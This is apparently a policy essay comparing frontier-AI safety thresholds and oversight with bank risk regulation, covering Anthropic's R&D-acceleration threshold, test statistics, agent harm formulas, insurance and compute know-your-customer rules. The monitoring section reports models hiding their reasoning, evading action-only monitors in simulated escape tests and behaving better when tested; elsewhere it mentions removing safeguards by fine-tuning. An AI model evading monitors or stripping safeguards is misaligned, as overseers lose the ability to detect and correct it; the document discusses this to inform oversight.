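Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that names dangerous abilities, sets thresholds for them and describes the precautions the company will take when a model reaches one. Each company writes its own definitions, runs most of the tests and decides whether its model has reached a threshold. German banks had much less freedom with their risk models. Regulators defined default, generally as 90 days without payment, and had to approve each model. A year later, anyone with the data could count the defaults.

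One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the speed of its own research. If AI helps to build better AI, development could outpace the company's safety work and everyone else's ability to monitor it. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold is met when the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of capability improvement, and automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling.

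In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the same document, where its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures in the private version and thought the public report understated it. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July. But METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low, and Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations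 leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold at that time. The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but readers could easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

METR published a broader study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unreleased test scores, internal records and interviews. Most of the team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, one index of test results gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

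Other indicators are even harder to interpret. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how that could fit with a doubling of the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Better methods depend on computing power to test ideas as well as on researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, four to nine times, and by more as the easy ideas run out. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

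Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the evidence was confidential and might help rivals speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's reason is serious, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would worsen the problem that the threshold is about. A bank's default estimates are also mostly secret, but the bank's supervisor sees them by right and can reject the model, while METR had access because Anthropic allowed it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of another part of the August report, relied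 only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but allowed it without redactions.

Anthropic changed its position within days of METR's findings, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the SEC on 10 November, stated that the company had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. In an earlier amendment, Anthropic had also admitted that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. Securities law makes a company liable to investors for misleading statements in a prospectus, and this seems to have led Anthropic to give a plainer account than it had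 in its voluntary safety reports.

Financial practice suggests two improvements. The first is an equivalent of the output floor, which limits how far a bank's own estimate can depart from a standard one. AI has no standard method to compare with, so someone would have to build one. The second, which would be quicker, is to treat a threshold as crossed whenever the plausible range includes it. Anthropic would have crossed the threshold in August under that rule, and a company that disliked the result would have a reason to measure more precisely. The drawback is that a range as wide as 1.1 to 2.9 would produce frequent false alarms.

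The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. A bank that dips into its capital buffer faces automatic limits on dividends and bonuses. For the stage it has now reached, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and do more security research. Its policy lists more demanding steps only as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

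### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a developer runs a dangerous request 1,000 times and the model refuses every time. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%. For large n it works out as:

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

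For 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. If users then made a million similar requests a day, that result would be consistent with up to 3,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

Even 0.3% is usually too generous, because the trials are seldom independent. Testers often write a few requests and reword them. If the 1,000 trials are 50 requests in 20 wordings each, and the outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the test contains about as much information as 95 independent trials:

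1,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 95

The bound rises to about 3.2%, ten times as high.

A larger sample does not help if the test is unlike real use. Users ask things the testers did not think of, and a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Attackers are the extreme case, because they search for requests that get past the safeguards and need only one. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting through. The developer of a closed model may notice those attempts. In the five-party example, User E runs an altered copy of Developer A's open-weight model at home, where nobody would notice them. E could also remove the safeguard by fine-tuning the model, which would make A's test irrelevant.

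Banks also have to extrapolate to rare events. Nobody has a thousand years of loan data, so banks can't directly measure losses in the one-in-a-thousand year that the Basel formula uses. But they see thousands of ordinary defaults every year, so they can at least check their estimates for the middle of the distribution. AI developers also see many ordinary errors, such as wrong answers to factual questions, but it is unclear whether those errors can be used to estimate how often a model would help with a cyberattack or deceive its developer.

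Developers therefore also rely on monitoring after release, often by having one AI model read another's actions and written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. When the institute tested models by telling them to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the research behind that report, adds that some of these changes came faster than the researchers had expected. As monitoring weakens, developers have to rely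 more on tests before release, which were never sufficient on their own.

### Loan arithmetic for AI agents

The most detailed attempt to apply the loan formula to AI comes from Nagaraj and Lee, the two Federal Reserve economists who also modelled cascades among agents. They replace default with harmful action:

Expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

If an agent has the same small chance h of doing harm at each of T steps, the probability of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Severity depends on the chance that people can undo the damage, which is the chance that they notice it in time multiplied by the chance that they can then repair it. Blast radius is everything the agent can reach, including through permissions it does not normally use but an attacker could activate.

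Bank D uses the altered model to draft replies to borrowers. Suppose it instead lets the model change accounts. Each session has 50 steps, and each step has a one in 10,000 chance of causing harm. Staff notice 80% of problems in time and can repair 75% of those.

| Loan | AI agent | D's agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of default | Chance of a harmful action in one session | 1 − 0.9999^50 ≈ 0.5% |
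| Loss given default | Share of the damage that remains | 1 − (0.80 × 0.75) = 40% |
| Exposure at default | Blast radius | $200,000 |

If a harmful action would affect everything within reach, the expected harm is 0.005 × 0.40 × $200,000, or $400 a session. If better-disguised behaviour cut the share of problems that staff notice to 40%, the expected harm would rise to $700. D can use these estimates to compare the cost of a stricter limit on the agent's access with the harm it would avoid. The formula also shows that more steps without review mean more risk, though the effect is smaller than Nagaraj and Lee suggest. They say the probability rises more than in proportion to the number of steps, but with their own formula, 100 steps give slightly less than twice the probability of 50.

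The inputs are hard to estimate. A bank can estimate default probabilities from many similar borrowers over many years, whereas harmful actions by agents are rare and attackers change their methods. The factors are also correlated. A successful attack makes harmful actions more likely, hides them from staff and widens the agent's access at once, so multiplying the averages underestimates the expected loss. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Attacks occurred in 3% of sessions but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. Nagaraj and Lee chose the simulation's parameters for illustration and describe estimating real ones as an unsolved problem.

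They also argue that capital has no equivalent for AI agents. A bank's losses are all in money, so one reserve can cover any of them, but there is no agreed way to measure a leaked medical record and a mistaken payment in the same unit. An agent's safeguards are not interchangeable either, since hours of human review cannot replace the ability to reverse a transaction. Some harm is also irreversible, so a reserve cannot undo it. From this they derive a theorem that only prevention can bring irreversible harm within acceptable limits.

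The theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because it assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. A bank can require an employee to approve every large payment before it goes out, which presumably counts as prevention under the theorem. The point about exchange rates is also overstated, since courts routinely put a price, if a rough one, on injuries, pollution and breaches of privacy. But the argument about irreversibility is right for harm on the scale of a pandemic.

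### Capital and insurance for AI harm

Money set aside for AI accidents would pay victims and give the people who take the risk more to lose. It could fully repair some harms, such as a fee that D's agent charged borrowers by mistake, but it could only compensate people for a data leak or an injury. It could not stop anyone from using a model that had already leaked.

Requiring developers to insure against the damage their models cause could give them a stronger reason to make those models safe. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and its next model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the owners can lose no more than the value of the company, so their expected loss is only $100 million. If the law required the company to carry $50 billion of insurance against such damage, the premium would have to be at least $500 million (1% of the coverage).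 The company would pay this before release, when it could still choose to spend the money on making the model safer. An insurer would also want evidence of safety, much as American boiler insurers in the nineteenth century inspected boilers before covering them.

Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. They can insure cars because accidents are frequent, mostly independent and limited in size, and AI catastrophes are none of these. If hundreds of customers use the same model, one flaw could bring hundreds of claims at once. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies.

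Nuclear insurance offers a partial solution. American law requires each nuclear site to carry $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the bill, up to a total of about $16 billion. If AI companies pooled their risks in the same way, each would have a financial reason to care about the others' safety. But the nuclear scheme also caps the industry's liability, so the public could have to pay for the worst accidents. For harms too large to insure, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse, based on the uninsurable risk the company took. The company would then pay before a catastrophe, but only if smaller accidents come first.

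With open weights, it is unclear who would hold the money. A gives its model away, so it earns nothing from each copy to pay an insurance premium. An insurer could not price the policy by use, because A does not know how many copies exist or what people do with them. A government could demand a deposit before release, as the United States does from coal mine owners, who get their bond back after restoring the land. But there is no comparable point at which the risk from a published model ends, so A might never get its deposit back, and only rich companies could afford to publish.

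D is in the easiest position. Basel rules already require it to hold capital against operational losses, which include losses from faulty software, whoever wrote it. Firm B, with 20 staff, could perhaps buy a small policy for the version it sells or publishes. E would not buy insurance, and insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate crimes anyway.

For victims of people like E, the closest precedent is the British fund that compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. Every motor insurer has to contribute, so careful drivers pay for the others through their premiums. An AI fund could draw on something like the levy on computing power that Thomas proposes for an industry regulator. The fund would compensate victims even if nobody identified the attacker, but E would pay nothing into it and would have no more reason to be careful than before.

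## Oversight through banks, cloud providers and model hosts

Regulators may have more influence over someone like User E, who runs an altered open-weight model at home, if they work through the companies such users deal with. A regulator that cannot reach the source of a risk can put duties on a firm it can reach, as American officials did with businesses that trade cryptocurrencies. The largest scheme of this kind is anti-money-laundering law, which makes banks check their customers.

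### How banks watch their customers

Supervisors do not oversee drug dealers directly, but many dealers eventually need a bank. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, writes the international standards for what the bank must then do. According to *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), the standard on customers requires a bank to verify who they are, identify the people who ultimately own a corporate customer, and understand the purpose of the relationship.

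Suppose a café opens an account and expects to deposit about $1,000 a day. If it starts depositing $9,500 in cash every day, the bank's software should raise an alert. If an analyst finds no innocent explanation, the bank sends the government a suspicious activity report. American law protects the bank from lawsuits over the report and forbids it to tell the customer about the report.

The café keeps each cash deposit just under $10,000 because American banks must automatically report larger cash transactions. Egan and Heim (2023) recount in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that few banks complied with the reporting rules until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reports then rose sharply, and more customers split up their deposits to stay under the threshold. Congress has since made this practice, called structuring,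 a crime in itself.

Even large banks can neglect these duties for years. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion. It had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024.

### Costs, excessive reporting and closed accounts

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States, and $274.1 billion worldwide, on financial-crime compliance in 2022. The effect of this spending is hard to measure because nobody knows how much money criminals launder. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that European authorities confiscated only 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. That figure excludes any crimes that people abandoned because they could not move the money. Bank reports also help investigators. The US tax agency has said that the main suspect appeared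 in such reports in more than 80% of the criminal cases it recommended for prosecution, though the reports may not have prompted the investigations.

American banks and other financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The economist Előd Takáts explained the incentive in a 2011 paper on "crying wolf". A bank that fails to report a launderer may face an enormous fine, while a needless report costs it very little, so it reports anything doubtful and officials struggle to pick out the serious cases. Takáts proposed lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report. In a survey of 19 large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on only 4% of its reports. Investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so the share of useful reports is probably higher than 4%.

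Banks also drop lawful customers who are expensive to check. In 2013 Barclays told many money-transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, that it would close their accounts. Many Somalis abroad used Dahabshiil to send money to their families. Between 2011 and 2018 the number of correspondent banks, which handle payments for banks in other countries, fell by about 20%. Falling profits explain some of the decline, but banks also blamed the cost of compliance.

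American officials have begun to reduce the burden on banks. According to *Distance from the Truth* (2026), the Treasury's financial-crime agency eased customer checks in February 2026 and proposed in April to overhaul the anti-money-laundering programmes that banks must run.

These duties would also be harder to apply to AI because bank analysts have decades of examples of money laundering, while nobody has a comparable catalogue of suspicious fine-tuning. I would expect a cloud provider facing large fines to report too much and to drop customers it found hard to understand.

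### Banks and the AI they use

Banks are the easiest intermediaries to start with, since supervisors already have authority over them. A British bank can pay another company to do some of its work, but it stays responsible for the result. For important services, the PRA expects the bank to have a plan for leaving the supplier and a contract that gives the bank and its regulators rights to information and audits.

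In the five-party example, Bank D drafts replies to borrowers with Firm B's altered version of Developer A's open-weight model, which Host C runs. D's contract with C could require C to give notice before changing the model, keep records of requests and prove which file it is running. A large bank could probably insist on these terms, but a small one might have to accept C's standard ones. Neither bank could use the contract to make A or B do anything.

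If D downloaded B's version and ran it on its own computers, it could keep borrowers' letters in-house, but it would have no supplier to audit and nobody obliged to warn it about flaws. Its duties would then come from the rules on its own systems, including model risk management where that applies.

British authorities addressed part of this problem in a joint statement published by the FCA and dated 15 May (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models*, 2026). They judged that frontier models' cyber abilities already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner, at greater speed and scale and lower cost. They told banks to fix software flaws faster and more often, consider automated defences, and keep track of the outside software in their networks, including open-source software. They said they did not intend to introduce new expectations. The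 statement deals mainly with the use of frontier models to attack banks and contains little about banks' own dependence on them.

### Suppliers that many banks share

Each bank can check its own supplier and still miss that all its competitors use the same one. The EU and Britain have therefore begun to oversee the most important suppliers directly.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. EU supervisors used these registers to choose which suppliers to designate as critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They published the first list on 18 November 2025. It names 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party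 providers under DORA*.

These suppliers face annual risk analyses, reporting duties and on-site inspections, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. It puts the number of EU supervisors at about 30, fewer than two per supplier, though staff from national authorities will join them. The EU overseers can only recommend changes. The strongest penalty is still applied through the banks, which national authorities can order to stop using a supplier as a last resort.

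Britain took longer. HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) says that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had monitored the risk since 2017 and warned in 2021 that reliance on a few providers could threaten financial stability. Parliament passed the necessary law in 2023. The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the four companies as the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Oracle's British company.

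Neither list includes an independent AI laboratory, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and Amazon do develop models, but officials chose them for the services they supply to financial firms, mostly cloud computing. Earlier in the year, a parliamentary committee had recommended that the Treasury designate both AI and cloud providers, according to Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026).

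The Treasury could still add an AI laboratory if enough financial firms came to depend on its service. But the FCA explains that British oversight covers only the resilience of the services a supplier provides to financial firms. Officials could ask Google how quickly it would restore a model after an outage, but whether that model would help an attacker is mostly outside their remit.

A's model would probably not appear under either regime. D's register of contracts would list C but not A, because neither D nor C has a contract with A. They didn't need one to use the weights. The registers would therefore not show a shared dependence on A's model, and banks' inventories have the same gap unless they name the original model.

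### Checking who rents computing power

Cloud providers are another place to look, because few organisations own enough chips to train a frontier model. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government make providers identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power. The provider already counts the hours each chip runs so that it can bill the customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which proposes audits of such records, converts them into operations like this:

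Compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the compute used to train GPT-4 and issuing warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of it. Above the threshold, the cloud provider would collect the customer's company registration details, its directors' names, and the birth dates, home addresses and identity numbers of its owners and key staff. The provider would report customers who matched a high-risk profile, for example because their funding was unclear or they asked for far more compute than current frontier models need. The government could order the provider to cut a customer off.

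This last power is the best argument for the scheme. Egan and Heim point out that officials cannot take back a chip after it has been exported, but a provider can stop renting one out at any time. The developer of a closed model can likewise cut off access to it.

The weakness of this oversight is that altering a model takes very little compute. Suppose a modern data-centre chip performs a peak of 10^15 operations a second, developers use 40% of that, and an hour on the chip costs $2.

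| | A trains the model | B fine-tunes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^19 |
| Chip-hours | 4.4 million | 29 |
| Rental cost | About $8.8 million | About $58 |
| Share of GPT-4's estimated compute | 30% | 0.0002% |

Even A would stay below the first warning level. B could finish in an afternoon on one eight-chip server, and its order would look like thousands of others. A threshold low enough to catch B would require checks on nearly everyone who rents a chip. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss smaller dangerous models and recommend other safeguards for them.

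Large customers could also split a project between providers, much as launderers split deposits. Egan and Heim would let providers share information to catch this, but antitrust law may discourage competitors from doing so. Customers could also hide their identity behind shell companies. The proposal relied on a new American register of company owners, due to begin in January 2024, to help with this. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the proposal has largely lost that support.

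A provider can know who a customer is without knowing what the customer is doing. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see the customer's data. Egan and Heim would rely on outward signs that the provider already knows, such as the number of chips and how they are connected.

### What became law in the United States

In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, make foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The draft did not require the same checks on American customers.

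Some commenters had already told the department that skilled attackers would get around identity checks. Others worried that the rule was too broad. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* notes that it would have covered services such as content delivery networks, which store copies of websites closer to their visitors.

The Department of Commerce does not appear to have finalised its proposed rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order behind the rule's AI reporting duty, but the order behind its identity checks came from his first term.

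Export law has since adopted a narrower version. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that rents significant computing power to companies based in China or other listed countries. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers, and those that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power, and reports that the government is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

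An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, counts as about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the rate assumed above, 760 chips would take about eight months to train A's model and just over two minutes to do B's fine-tuning. The rule could slow a Chinese company that wanted to train a frontier model abroad, but it would do almost nothing about derivatives.

The rule applies to the chips because the government's power over cloud rental is uncertain. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that the bureau has not interpreted existing law as letting it control cloud services. A bill to change this passed the House on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins, and then went to a Senate committee. The brief warns that the Senate version would be easy to avoid because it covers companies that rent raw computing power but not those that train a model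 on a managed platform.

A separate January rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows some chip exports to China if the recipient checks its own customers and blocks unauthorised remote access. American officials would struggle to confirm that a data centre in China was complying.

### A register of tested open models

The public register in Thomas's plan would put duties on businesses that deploy open-weight models. A government agency would test the models at public expense. If a model failed, anyone could submit a repaired version but would have to pay for the new test. American companies could deploy only models on the register, and would have to attest that they had not weakened safeguards or made the models more dangerous.

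Public testing is a good answer to the question of who pays. It would be wasteful for a thousand companies each to test whether the same model can help with biological weapons, and few of them would be competent to do it. The register would also give C a simple rule to follow.

The attestation is harder to get right, because the company that deploys a model is often not the one that altered it. D could truthfully state that it had done no fine-tuning, even if B had removed every safeguard. The law would have to require a statement from each company in the chain. American banks have been able to rely on what a corporate customer told them about its owners unless they had reason to doubt it, and D could rely on B's statement in the same way.

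B might also be honestly mistaken. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can accidentally weaken its safeguards. A better duty would be to test the model on a standard set of dangerous requests before and after the change and report both results. The agency could supply the test, and a company of B's size could run it in a day. The agency would need to make spot checks and keep part of the test secret so that nobody could train a model to pass it.

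The register must also specify which file it lists. If it lists only A's original, any derivative is either banned or approved without a test. If every derivative needs its own entry, the queue could reach hundreds of thousands of files. The agency could test the original and the most popular derivatives itself, and accept before-and-after results for the rest.

### Who the duties reach

Applied to the example, the three kinds of control and Thomas's register work very unevenly.

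| Party | Duties that could apply | Likely effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer A | Customer checks when it rents chips | None at a GPT-4 threshold |
| Firm B | A statement about its changes, if the law covers firms that alter models | Useful if B wants customers like D |
| Host C | Running only registered models; identifying large customers | Strong for models it runs, weak for downloads |
| Bank D | Outsourcing rules; attestation | Strong |
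| User E | None that officials could enforce | None |

C's download page is the only place where a duty might affect E. The law could stop C from offering unregistered models to the public, which would make them harder to find. But E needs to download the file only once, and other sites, including foreign ones, could offer it. After that, the cloud provider's records are no help either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that they do not cover computers that people own.

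How much use this leaves out depends partly on what fits on a private machine. The memory needed to hold a model is roughly:

Memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but users commonly compress models to about 4 bits per weight with a modest loss of quality.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
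| A's model | 70 billion | 35 GB | Two 24 GB gaming cards |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 59 GB | A desktop with 96 GB of shared memory |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 336 GB | A 512 GB desktop, about $10,000 in 2025 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server with eight 80 GB chips |

The largest open models are therefore too big for most homes, but E can run A's model on equipment that many video-game players own.

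Nobody counts the text that people generate privately, so an estimate has to rest on assumptions. Suppose 5 million people run open models at home and each generates text for an hour a day, at 20 tokens a second:

5 million × 3,600 × 20 = 360 billion tokens a day

Google said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 42 trillion a day. Home use would equal less than 1% of that. Google's figure includes input text, so the share would be several times higher in a like-for-like comparison, but still small, especially relative to the traffic of all AI companies combined.

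This supports Thomas's view that rules will cover business use better than individual use, and that businesses account for most of the volume. Thomas adds that businesses account for much of the risk, which is true of accidents. A bank's faulty letters could mislead thousands of borrowers, while a mistake on E's computer mostly affects E. But it is less true of deliberate misuse, because anyone planning a cyberattack has good reason to avoid a host that keeps records. One home machine running continuously could produce about 1.7 million tokens a day, which is plenty for one attacker. The duties could cover more than 95% of use and still miss a large part of the most dangerous use.

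### Small hosts and private customers

Large cloud providers already have compliance departments, but many hosts are small. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), a submission on the draft American rule, the trade body i2Coalition told the Commerce Department that most of its members were small or medium-sized businesses.

Suppose C has 50,000 users and pays an outside service $1.50 to check each one's identity document. The checks would cost $75,000, which C could perhaps afford. C would spend more on staff to resolve failed checks, protect the documents and decide what to report. These costs are not much lower for a smaller company, so they would push customers towards the biggest providers. Exempting small hosts would avoid that, but people with something to hide would then use them.

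It would be better to base the duties on what a customer does. C could let people download models and run small jobs with an ordinary account, and ask for identification only when someone rented hundreds of chips. For everyone else, C would check models against the register and remove a file when the agency sent a reasoned order. This would catch fewer people than universal checks, but C could carry it out.

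Privacy is another reason for restraint. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics consider customer checks for cloud services incompatible with privacy rules. It also questions whether monitoring customers' activity at the required scale would be legally and commercially feasible for providers. Egan and Heim's proposal avoids the most serious of these problems because it covers only a handful of very large customers and does not let the provider read their code or data.

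Identifying everyone who downloads a model would be much more intrusive. The list would include journalists, academics and people studying a model's flaws. A government could use it to find its critics, and hackers might steal it. Some researchers would stop downloading controversial models, including the ones that most need outside scrutiny. E could avoid the list by copying the file from a friend.

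Any host that must report or refuse customers should also have to give them reasons and a quick appeal. Bank customers often get neither, partly because the law forbids banks to reveal that they have filed a report. Secrecy can be justified during a criminal investigation, but a student whose account a host closed because of an unusual fine-tuning job should be able to find out why.
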